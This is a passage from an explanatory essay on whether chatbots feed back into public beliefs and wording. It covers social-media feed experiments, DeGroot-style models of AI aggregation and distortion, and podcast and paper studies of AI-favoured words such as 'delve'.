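Accuracy tests also depend on an outside standard. The researchers checked the claims with another AI that searched the web. This method works well for old, thoroughly investigated conspiracy theories, but for a newer claim, the search might return pages containing text that earlier models had helped write. A model could then pass the test by repeating an earlier model's mistake.

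## The view that the loop is too weak to steer beliefs

Sceptics doubt that an influence can survive a full turn of the belief loop, because each step passes on only part of it. Suppose a chatbot's answer on some subject lies 10 points from public opinion. Half the people who write about the subject have asked the chatbot, and they move 16 percent of the way to its answer, roughly what Costello and colleagues' figures imply for one persuasive dialogue. The writers' average opinion then moves by 0.5 × 0.16 × 10 = 0.8 points. If new writing makes up a quarter of the next model's training text on the subject, that model's answer moves by 0.2 points, which moves the writers by another 0.016 points.

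The loop strength here is 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.02, so repeating the loop forever would raise the shift only from 0.8 points to 0.82. The figures are invented, but any three fractions well below 1 have a small product.

The argument assumes that people return to their starting view before each turn. If they start from their most recent belief instead, the shift grows to 6.2 points after ten turns and approaches 13.3 points with further turns. The argument therefore requires influences to wear off between turns as well as to be small.

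### Why sceptics expect small effects

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, point to the poor record of professional persuaders. Political advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the 2024 US presidential election. Yet two political scientists who combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate, and nine new experiments gave the same average. Commercial advertising does a little better, but a 1 percent increase in a brand's advertising budget typically raises its sales by only about 0.1 percent.

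According to Simon and Altay, people adjust their beliefs toward new information, but usually only slightly and not for long. Fact-checking, for example, reliably reduces false beliefs about politicians' claims but hardly changes how people feel about the politicians or how they vote. People also learn from friends, television and their own experience, so even a large change in one source may only slightly change the information they receive overall.

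### The experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The main precedent is the recommendation feed, which shows people what they are likely to click on and uses their clicks to train the next round of recommendations. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that this process led YouTube viewers to more and more extreme videos. Qiu and colleagues call the echo chambers of such systems the closest analogy to lock-in by language models, although they note that reviews of the research are inconclusive.

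During the 2020 US election, academics tested the theory with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and had no power to block the results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from 54 to 36 percent of their feeds, or from 143 to 92 on a typical day. Posts from the other side rose only from 21 to 28 percent, because many of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning.

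The researchers measured eight political attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party compared with one's own. Seven of the eight effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. A shift of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of the population past about 5 percent of other people.

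Politics may be too small a part of Facebook to matter much. It made up about 7 percent of what the median user saw. People in the experiment were also more likely than before to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that reducing reshared posts also had no effect on polarized opinions. Removing political ads for six weeks before the election did not affect them either.

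### The experiments on YouTube recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube, with real videos and recommendations. In three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. A balanced version of the site always offered two videos from each side, while a slanted version offered three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. Including a fourth experiment, 8,883 people took part and watched for an average of 23 minutes.

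The slanted version changed what people watched. Conservatives, for instance, chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos. But it had a clear effect on policy opinions in only one of the three experiments. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

In the fourth experiment, researchers showed people fixed sequences of increasingly extreme videos, much like the process Tufekci described. The sequences didn't make viewers more extreme, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by CSSLab, the lab of some of the researchers.

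The first three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they are unlikely to have missed a big immediate effect by chance. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what years of viewing would do, or whether a small group of vulnerable people reacts differently.

### Shifts that did not reverse on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had found nothing because they had only switched algorithms off (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. The team paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed.

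The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more of the attitude named.

| Attitude | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
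| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched to it started following conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

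This is a small feedback loop, since the algorithm changed whom people followed and those choices changed what they saw next. It also suggests how influence can last even if people forget each post within a day.

The evidence has some weak points. People who already used the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, so they may react differently from other users. There were only about 1,200 of them, and the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents. The researchers also used the group that switched the algorithm off to infer that the effects last, and did not follow the newly exposed users after the seven weeks.

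Other researchers have changed affective polarization itself. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile and antidemocratic posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users and moved them up or down for ten days. This shifted how warmly people felt toward the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

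Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. For up to six months, a browser extension gave most of them one of five new rankings, which favoured material such as reliable news or posts that appeal to both parties. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the drop offset roughly two and a half years of growth. The effect on the full index of polarization was only 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on news knowledge or empathy for the other party.

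### What a short experiment can miss

Suppose a feed shifts its users' views by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift is 0.03, well below the 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. After ten years it is 1.2, a very large change. But if half of the accumulated shift wears off every month, it never exceeds 0.02. To tell these two cases apart, a three-month experiment would have to distinguish a shift of 0.03 from one of just under 0.02.

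One of the researchers behind the X experiment made a similar point in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). The effects were small by the usual standards, but they appeared within seven weeks, and people have used such feeds for years. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may also take longer to change than opinions about the news.

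Some evidence suggests that effects don't simply accumulate over time. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between long-time and recent Facebook users. Six months of treatment in Stray and colleagues' study produced a slightly smaller change than ten days in Piccardi and colleagues' study. But the two teams changed feeds and measured feelings differently, and Stray and colleagues couldn't alter what people saw on their phones.

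Experiments can also miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose a feed moves public opinion by 3 points, 1 directly and 2 through friends, journalists and politicians whom the feed has also influenced. An experimenter who changes the feed of a few thousand people removes only the direct point. The other 2 points reach the treated and control groups alike, so they don't show up in the comparison, however long the experiment lasts.

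Stray and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure such effects. They expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization further, partly because people who post for a living would adapt to what the new ranking rewards. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) also focuses on how rankings reshape an audience over time, which a single reordering of posts can't show.

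The choice of outcome also matters. Researchers looked mainly for polarization because feeds are tailored to each user and might push people apart. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers mostly train a language model to suit all its users together, so it may push them in the same direction, which needn't increase polarization. On X, opinions moved to the right while affective polarization stayed the same.

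### Whether the same limits apply to AI

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that AI will do little to spread falsehoods because a lack of supply has never limited their spread. The internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone could read, yet the average user sees very little of it. Most of its audience is a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Making misinformation cheaper to produce doesn't give readers more time or appetite for it. AI can also make reliable news more appealing, and since most people read mostly reliable news, the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much to outweigh that effect.

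Simon and Altay later looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that AI had mattered much less than other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie.

Both arguments apply best to deliberate campaigns. Simon, Altay and Mercier largely set aside the mistakes that AI makes when well-meaning people use it, and they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies. The resident who asks about the congestion charge wants an answer, not misinformation, but she gets the chatbot's framing with it. A low demand for falsehoods therefore does little to protect her from a reply that is accurate but slanted.

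Old human text also limits drift. In the opening example, it is why opinion stops at 13.3 points even when people forget their starting view. If the next model learned only from new writing, opinion would drift by 0.8 points every turn without limit. But old text does little to limit drift on new subjects, such as a charge that a council proposed last month, because little older text about them exists.

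Rival models may also push beliefs in different directions. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and the same could be true of chatbots. Suppose half the public uses a model that leans 10 points one way and half uses one that leans 10 points the other way. If everyone moves 16 percent of the way toward their model's position, average opinion doesn't change, but the two halves end up 3.2 points apart. Competition therefore does more to keep average opinion stable than to keep people in agreement. It doesn't keep the average stable when rival models share a bias, and the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested leaned toward gun control when they edited people's posts.

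### Small effects on very large numbers of people

Hundreds of millions of people may use the same model, so an effect that hardly matters to any one of them can still change public opinion. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and everyone moves by 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, as in the X experiment. On an evenly divided question, one side would grow from 50 to about 55 percent, which means about 10 million of 200 million users would change sides. The share with views more than two standard deviations from the original average in that direction would rise by about a third, from 2.3 to 3.0 percent.

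Most everyday influences point in different directions, so they don't add up like this. If 100 million people each received a random push of about one point, their average opinion would typically move by 0.0001 points. If one model pushed them all in the same direction, the average would move by a full point.

However, a large audience makes the model's direct influence important without making the loop strong. In the opening example, loop strength is 0.02 whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. It rises only if users make up a larger share of the people whose writing reaches the next model, and it would be 0.04 if all of those people had asked the chatbot. Even then, nearly all of the shift would come from the bias itself, and a developer could mostly undo the shift by removing the bias, unless people had meanwhile changed whom they listen to, as they did on X.

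## How training weights and update speed decide whether errors grow

A chatbot trained on everyone's writing could give each person the benefit of what all the others know, or it could repeat whatever the largest or loudest group believes. Whether chatbots lock in errors or help correct them is disputed, and the answer depends partly on which of these happens. Economists have studied the question with a simple model of how people learn from each other.

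### Learning by averaging

In DeGroot learning, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, everyone starts with an estimate of some number. In each round, people tell their contacts their current estimate and replace it with a weighted average of what they hear. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a rule of thumb that isn't designed to draw correct inferences. People never ask where an estimate came from, so they count the same information more than once.

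Suppose a city has a majority group and a minority group half as large. Each person starts with one equally good piece of evidence, and nobody gets any more. The majority's average estimate is 1 and the minority's is 0, so the best estimate from everyone's evidence is 0.667.

People mostly listen to their own group, though. Homophily measures how much more likely a link is within a group than between groups. If homophily is 5, members of the majority give 10/11 of their weight to their own group, and members of the minority give 5/7 to theirs. After one round, the majority's belief is 0.909 and the minority's is 0.286. After two rounds, they are 0.852 and 0.464, and eventually both reach 0.759. The majority makes up 67 percent of the people but has 76 percent of the influence on that final belief.

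### Adding an AI that averages everyone

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI aggregator to this network, meaning an AI that averages people's beliefs and reports the result back to them. (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, two of the researchers, also worked on the earlier model in which AI advice replaces learning.) Its effect depends on three quantities:

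- The training weights set how much each group's beliefs count in the AI's average. The majority's share is α. It may be high because the majority writes more, or low because a developer has reweighted the data.
- Reliance, β, is the weight people give the AI's answer. The rest goes to their contacts.
- The refresh parameter, ρ, is the share of its last answer that the AI keeps in each round, so a low ρ means fast updating.

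The AI's first answer is a weighted average of people's initial beliefs. After that,

AI's next answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

person's next belief = β × AI's last answer + (1 − β) × average of contacts' beliefs.

Everyone again ends up with the same belief. If *p* lists the initial beliefs, *T* is the table of weights people give each other, and **α** lists the training weights, the consensus is

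(**α** + **z***T*)*p* / (1 + sum of **z**), where **z** = (1 − ρ)**α**[*I* − (*I* − *B*)*T*]⁻¹.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the diagonal of *B* lists each person's reliance. The formula averages the AI's first answer, **α***p*, with what people believe after talking once, *Tp*. Each entry of **z** is one person's long-run influence relative to the AI's.

The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and the efficient answer, 0.667 in the example. When both groups rely on the AI equally, the formula reduces to a mixture of the majority's training weight and the consensus people would have reached without AI. With β at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, it is

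0.463 × α + 0.537 × 0.759.

| Majority's share of training weight | Consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.092 |
| 90% | 0.824 | 0.157 |
| 67% (its share of the population) | 0.716 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 0.639 | 0.028 |

The AI does better than conversation alone if the majority's share of the training weight is between about 36 and 76 percent, and it does best at 56 percent. A representative sample helps but isn't ideal, because the AI has to offset the extra influence that the majority gets from conversation.

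### Why slow updating can help

The next table changes only the refresh parameter.

| ρ | Consensus with 90% on the majority | With 67% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fast) | 0.813 | 0.723 | 0.659 |
| 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.716 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 (slow) | 0.865 | 0.690 | 0.565 |

An AI that updates slowly keeps giving something close to its first answer, which it calculated before the groups had influenced each other. People gradually move toward that answer, so the consensus approaches the majority's training weight. This helps if the weight is 67 percent and hurts if it is 90 percent. With equal weights, slow updating turns a nearly perfect result into one worse than having no AI.

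The main theorem is about robust training weights, which reduce the learning gap for every level of homophily in some range and for every combination of reliance by the two groups, from just above 0 to just below 1. It doesn't imply that slower is always better. If the majority is π times the size of the minority, and the range of homophily starts above 2π and ends above 20π, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that ρ has a threshold between 0 and 1. Below the threshold, the set of robust weights has measure zero, so a weight chosen at random has zero probability of being robust. Above it, the set has positive measure. Their proof also shows that the threshold is at least 0.5.

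The threshold can be much higher. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and homophily could be anywhere from 5 to 41, the equations put the threshold at about 0.98, which means the AI would have to keep about 98 percent of its last answer in every round. Just above that threshold, the only robust choice is to give the majority about 61 percent of the training weight. If the developer knows that homophily is 5 and is uncertain only about reliance, the threshold drops to about 0.69. If the developer knows both homophily and reliance, some training weights help at any update speed.

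Slow updating is thus needed largely because the developer doesn't know who talks to whom or who uses the AI. These details strongly affect the result when the AI updates quickly, but matter much less when it remains close to a fixed summary of people's original beliefs. Under the theorem, the AI must also succeed in extreme cases, such as one where the majority relies on it almost completely and the minority hardly uses it. A developer who could rule out such cases might be able to update faster.

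### Giving more weight to one group

If both groups rely on the AI equally, a majority share above π²/(π² + 1), or 80 percent in the example, always makes the learning gap larger than it would be without AI. Above that threshold, the gap also grows with homophily, because the majority gains influence both in conversation and in the training data.

Favouring the minority has a less predictable effect. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the minority gets more than half the training weight and reliance is low enough, the AI helps only at intermediate levels of homophily. In the table, reliance stays at 0.2, ρ at 0.5 and the efficient answer at 0.667.

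| Homophily | Consensus without AI | With 90% on the majority | With 40% on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.778 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 0.869 | 0.509 |

Giving the majority 40 percent of the training weight overcorrects at a homophily of 2, where there is little to correct, but helps at 5. At 20, the groups talk to each other so little that the AI becomes their main connection, and its tilt toward the minority dominates the result. A developer who chose 40 percent because it worked in one city could do harm by using it in another.

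### Local models against one global model

A single AI may also give the wrong people influence on a topic. In another version of the model, only the majority has evidence about topic 1, and only the minority has evidence about topic 2. The right answer to both is 1, and people without evidence start at 0.

A local aggregator learns about its topic only from the group with evidence, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. It could be a newspaper or a specialised AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve the consensus on both topics compared with having none, and that replacing them with one global AI makes the consensus worse on at least one topic.

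In the running example, suppose each group gives a weight of 0.2 to its own topic's aggregator and 0.1 to the other one. The global AI has a reliance of 0.2 and equal training weights.

| | Error on topic 1 | Error on topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.241 | 0.759 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.144 | 0.491 |
| One global AI | 0.361 | 0.639 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against large language models than it may seem. The global AI has to use the same training weights for both topics, so giving more weight to the experts on one topic means giving less to the experts on the other. Its two errors always add up to 1, while those of the local aggregators add up to less. A language model that learned to follow doctors on medicine and engineers on bridges would avoid this trade-off, even if one company trained it on everyone's text. The mathematical model also treats an uninformed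 person's 0 as a belief, though many such people would write nothing on the subject.

### When distortions die out

The consensus in these examples always stays between the lowest and highest initial beliefs. An AI can give some initial beliefs too much influence, but it can't push the public outside that range. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) study a system in which errors can keep growing.

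They track the average distortion of people's beliefs and the distortion of the AI's output, both measured as distance from the truth. Let *v* be verification, the share of distortion that people remove in each round by checking facts or forgetting falsehoods. Let *m* be the share of their information that comes from AI, and let *s* be social amplification, the factor by which distortion grows as people pass it on. The AI keeps a share *g* of its old distortion when it retrains. Without any filtering of AI output,

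society's next distortion = (1 − *v*) × [(1 − *m*)*s* × society's distortion + *m* × AI's distortion]

AI's next distortion = *g* × AI's distortion + (1 − *g*) × society's distortion.

Distortions die out from any starting point if

(1 − *v*)[(1 − *m*)*s* + *m*] < 1.

To see why, suppose that society and the AI are equally distorted. Retraining then leaves the AI unchanged, whatever *g* is, so the outcome depends on whether the first equation returns less distortion than went in. If *v* is 0.2, *m* is 0.3 and *s* is 1.2, the left side is 0.912, and distortions disappear. If *s* is 1.5 instead, the left side is 1.08, and distortions grow.

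The speed of retraining doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how quickly distortion grows or shrinks. With *g* at 0.5, distortion eventually halves about every 12 rounds in the stable case and doubles about every 13 in the unstable one. With *g* at 0.9, doubling takes about 25 rounds.

Homophily also leaves the threshold unchanged, although local errors last longer in a divided society.

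Where filtering of AI output is needed, Bos and Bosi's formula requires less of it as the AI share grows. They conclude the opposite, but their proof is for societies that would be stable without AI, where (1 − *v*)*s* is below 1. In those societies the condition above holds for every AI share, so no filtering is needed. With *v* at 0.2 and *s* at 1.5, filtering is needed, and the requirements are as follows.

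| AI share of information | Share of AI distortion to filter out |
|---|---|
| 10% | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 12.5% |
| 50% or more | None |

More AI makes this society more stable because people magnify each other's distortions by 50 percent, while the AI passes them on without magnifying them. AI could still destabilise a society if it made people check less. With *s* at 1.2 and an AI share of one half, the system is stable when people remove 20 percent of distortion per round, but unstable when they remove only 5 percent. Bos and Bosi assume such an effect in an extension, where more AI and more distorted AI both discourage checking, but they don't measure it.

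Filtering can also target the most influential accounts. Suppose 10 percent of accounts have 60 percent of the long-run influence. By the paper's equations, filtering out all the AI distortion that reaches those accounts does as much as filtering out 60 percent of it for everyone. That would be more than enough to stabilise the society in the table at an AI share of 30 percent.

Runaway error is possible only if *s* is above 1. If people only average what they hear, *s* is at most 1, and any amount of verification makes distortions die out. The appendix that motivates the equations starts from ordinary averaging and adds amplification only at the end, which Bos and Bosi attribute to repetition, resharing and ranking algorithms. These could well expose more people to a false claim, but an *s* above 1 means the beliefs themselves become more distorted, as when people exaggerate a story each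 time they retell it. The equations are also an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show that small errors would start to grow but not how far they would go.

### What averaging leaves out

The AI aggregator model lacks the steady supply of independent evidence that verification provides. Acemoglu and colleagues give each person only one signal, at the start, so they measure how well society pools old evidence. Even with a learning gap of zero, people could be wrong if all the original signals came from the same faulty forecast. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* describes a variant of DeGroot learning in which people update on their own signals before averaging with their neighbours. If everyone in the two-group city also moved slightly toward the truth in each round, they would all eventually reach it, and the training weights would affect only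 how wrong they were on the way.

Slow updating is also a disadvantage when new evidence arrives. An AI that keeps 98 percent of its last answer each round still gets half of its current answer from what it said 34 rounds ago. That does no harm when the facts are fixed, but the AI would be slow to reflect how traffic changes after a city introduces a new charge.

Pure averaging also implies that people completely abandon their starting views. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which examines word choice, instead assumes that each writer keeps a fixed preference while partly conforming to a shared model. The writers and the model then settle into an equilibrium, even though the model keeps retraining on their writing. Retraining changes the wording they partly conform to, but it needn't make them all write alike. If beliefs work similarly, the two groups might move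 closer together without ever reaching a consensus.

Finally, real language models don't just average what people tell them. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) tested networks of models that exchanged opinions. The models approached agreement at about the rate DeGroot's theory predicts, but their final opinions had little to do with their initial ones. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models typically moved toward a particular position on each topic, usually after one round of discussion. Some models failed to adopt the opinion the researchers had assigned them even before the discussion began.

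Even a slight leaning of this kind determines the final belief in the AI aggregator model. Suppose 1 percent of the new material in each of the AI's updates comes from a fixed position of its own. Because nothing else in the network is fixed, everyone eventually adopts that position, right or wrong, regardless of the training weights.

However, with the reliance and refresh speed used above, public opinion would take about 480 rounds to move halfway to the AI's position. If 20 percent of the material came from the AI's own position, it would take about 23 rounds. If each round requires a new model release, the weaker leaning would hardly matter, while the stronger one could move public opinion substantially within a few years of frequent releases.

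## Whether people take up the wording of AI

The outcome of every mathematical model so far depends on how far people move toward what an AI tells them. This is easiest to measure in wording, because researchers can count words in old and new text without asking anyone what they think. But they can't tell from a count whether a scientist left in a chatbot's "we delve into" or wrote the phrase herself because she had read it so often. The next model can train on the sentence in either case, but only in the second has AI changed how she writes without it.

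### From writing to speech

Researchers have turned to studying speech because people can't paste AI text into a conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues) compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that AI-style words such as "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks. However, speakers often work from notes, which a chatbot may have written.

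For *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after it. Words that AI overuses became about 23 percent more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms hardly changed in frequency. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but the word was so rare that the rise could be due to chance, and "realm", another supposed AI word, fell by 18 percent.

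Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after ChatGPT's release, but the episodes varied in length. Lex Fridman's show supplied 21 percent of the words in the first period and 31 percent in the second, so the habits of one host and his guests could account for some of the change. Anderson and colleagues also stress that they could not know how people would have spoken if ChatGPT had never existed.

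### "Delve" in 824,634 podcast episodes

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tried to estimate this in a much larger project, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, last updated July 2026). They started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published since 2017.

The researchers removed scripted speech in two steps. First, they used software to identify the voices in a ten-minute slice from the middle of each episode, and kept only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges. Then they trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech by its sound, using human ratings based on signs such as filler words, repetitions and hesitations. The classifier was about 90 percent accurate on recordings it hadn't trained on. The two steps left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

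The team identified the words that ChatGPT favours by having OpenAI's models edit texts from before ChatGPT's release and comparing the two versions. "Delve" ranked highest. When GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds of the word appearing rose about 380-fold.

The team then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. For "delve", they picked 100 other words whose popularity had followed a similar path over the previous six years. They left out words with similar meanings, which might have risen or fallen along with "delve", and words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or rarely. Popularity here is the logarithm of the share of episodes that contain a word, and the prediction for "delve" is

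*w*₁ × popularity of word 1 + *w*₂ × popularity of word 2 + … + *w*₁₀₀ × popularity of word 100.

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The team chose the weights that best reproduced how often "delve" was used before the release and kept them fixed afterwards. The table shows how far actual use then differed from the prediction.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
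|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across categories | +9% | −35% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 44 percent rise runs from 22 to 63 percent. In sports podcasts, the word was used 7 percent less than predicted. As a check, the team repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word. None departed from its earlier pattern as sharply as "delve" did.

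Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, use of 28 grew faster after its release than the method predicted, and use of 8 grew more slowly. The evidence on individual words was strong for 13 of those 28 and 2 of those 8. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than predicted, but "delve" has not.

### Other explanations for the rise

Anderson and colleagues point out that many AI-favoured words were becoming more popular before 2022. ChatGPT may therefore have picked up a trend that would have continued anyway. The synthetic control allows for steady trends. Yakura and colleagues also tested 28 earlier months as if each had been the release date, and found almost no change in the growth of the words ChatGPT favours. An old trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, though another cause that began in 2023 could have contributed.

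AI-written notes are harder to rule out. The classifier is based on how speech sounds, so a host who chats naturally from questions that ChatGPT wrote would pass. Few such hosts would be needed to produce the rise, because if people normally said "delve" in 5 percent of episodes, a 44 percent rise would add only about two episodes in every hundred. The lack of a rise in sports podcasts fits either explanation, since sports hosts may have read less AI text or may rely less on prepared questions.

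The podcasts also don't show which speakers used ChatGPT. Some may have picked up "delve" from colleagues or from papers that ChatGPT helped write. That would still be AI influence, but through the social loop.

### An experiment with 496 people

Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary by having 496 people play a guessing game. In each of 12 rounds, a chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player had to identify it and then describe it aloud. The chatbot always used the same word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", and the researchers chose that word at random.

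During the game, players used the chatbot's word in 61 percent of cases and the alternative in 17 percent. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and still used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. When players finally chose directly between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

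Because the assignment was random, the chatbot must have caused the difference, and nobody was reading from notes. But the delay was only three minutes, and players were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, so they had some reason to keep using words that had already worked. The effect was also about as large as in studies of people talking to each other, so it isn't peculiar to AI.

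Switching the chatbot from one synonym to the other moved the players' usage by about 36 percentage points, which means that, in the belief loop, they gave its wording a weight of about 0.36. The equivalent figure for "delve" in public speech must be far lower. Suppose the word appears in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts. Editing by GPT-3.5 multiplies the odds by 380, which puts the word in about 27 percent of the abstracts it edits. If people's use then rose by 44 percent, to 1.44 in every 1,000, they would have moved less than 0.2 percent of the way to the model's level. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from abstracts and podcasts, but it shows that a clearly detectable change in speech can still be tiny compared with the gap between people's usage and a model's.

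### Avoiding words that sound like AI

People can also start avoiding a word once they associate it with AI. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to appear less often in the abstracts of online papers in April 2024, soon after researchers had pointed out that ChatGPT overuses them. Use of "significant" kept rising. It is so common that it raises little suspicion, and fewer people had read that ChatGPT overuses it.

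In *How Did Writing Change At CHI*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) think "delve" became less common because the models changed, not because authors began avoiding AI words. They analysed all 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. They argue that if authors were avoiding AI words, both should have fallen.

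That argument is weak, because authors can only avoid the words they know about. The two explanations probably apply at different times. GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, still raised the odds of "delve" in abstracts about 40-fold, so new models are unlikely to have started a decline that began in April. GPT-5 used "delve" less than human authors did, so authors who used it had little left to remove.

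Changes in the models also don't easily explain why people now say "delve" less than the synthetic control predicts. People who had only stopped seeing the word would return to their old habits, but embarrassment might make them drop it altogether. However, the synthetic control's weights were chosen to match the years before ChatGPT, so its prediction for 2026 is less reliable than its prediction for 2024.

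Punctuation can get the same reputation. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) describes the long dash as an informal hallmark of AI text, partly because most keyboards have no key for it. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists reasons people give for flagging a text as AI-written, including curly quotation marks, bold type, groups of three and the word "whilst". A careful writer who avoided everything on such a list would have to give up habits she had long before ChatGPT.

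But a bad reputation doesn't always reduce use. In CHI papers, dashes used as punctuation rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. A single year could be an exception, though.

When people avoid AI wording, they weaken the loop only for the features they recognise. The 481 players who didn't notice the chatbot's vocabulary had no reason to avoid it.

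### Whether writers are becoming more alike

Writing as a whole may become more uniform even as individual words come and go. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for this in more than 880,000 texts. They measured each text's complexity by features such as how many words appear only once and how far apart grammatically linked words are, then calculated how much complexity varied between texts.

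After ChatGPT's release, variance fell in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. The abstracts were already growing more alike, but their variance began to fall nearly three times as fast. The amount of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later falls in variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both measures to predict each month's variance, with only 83 months of data.

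These trends could come entirely from text that AI wrote or polished. Morteza Dehghani, one of the researchers, argues in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use AI "start writing more like LLMs" because they want their writing to sound powerful. The study didn't test this claim.

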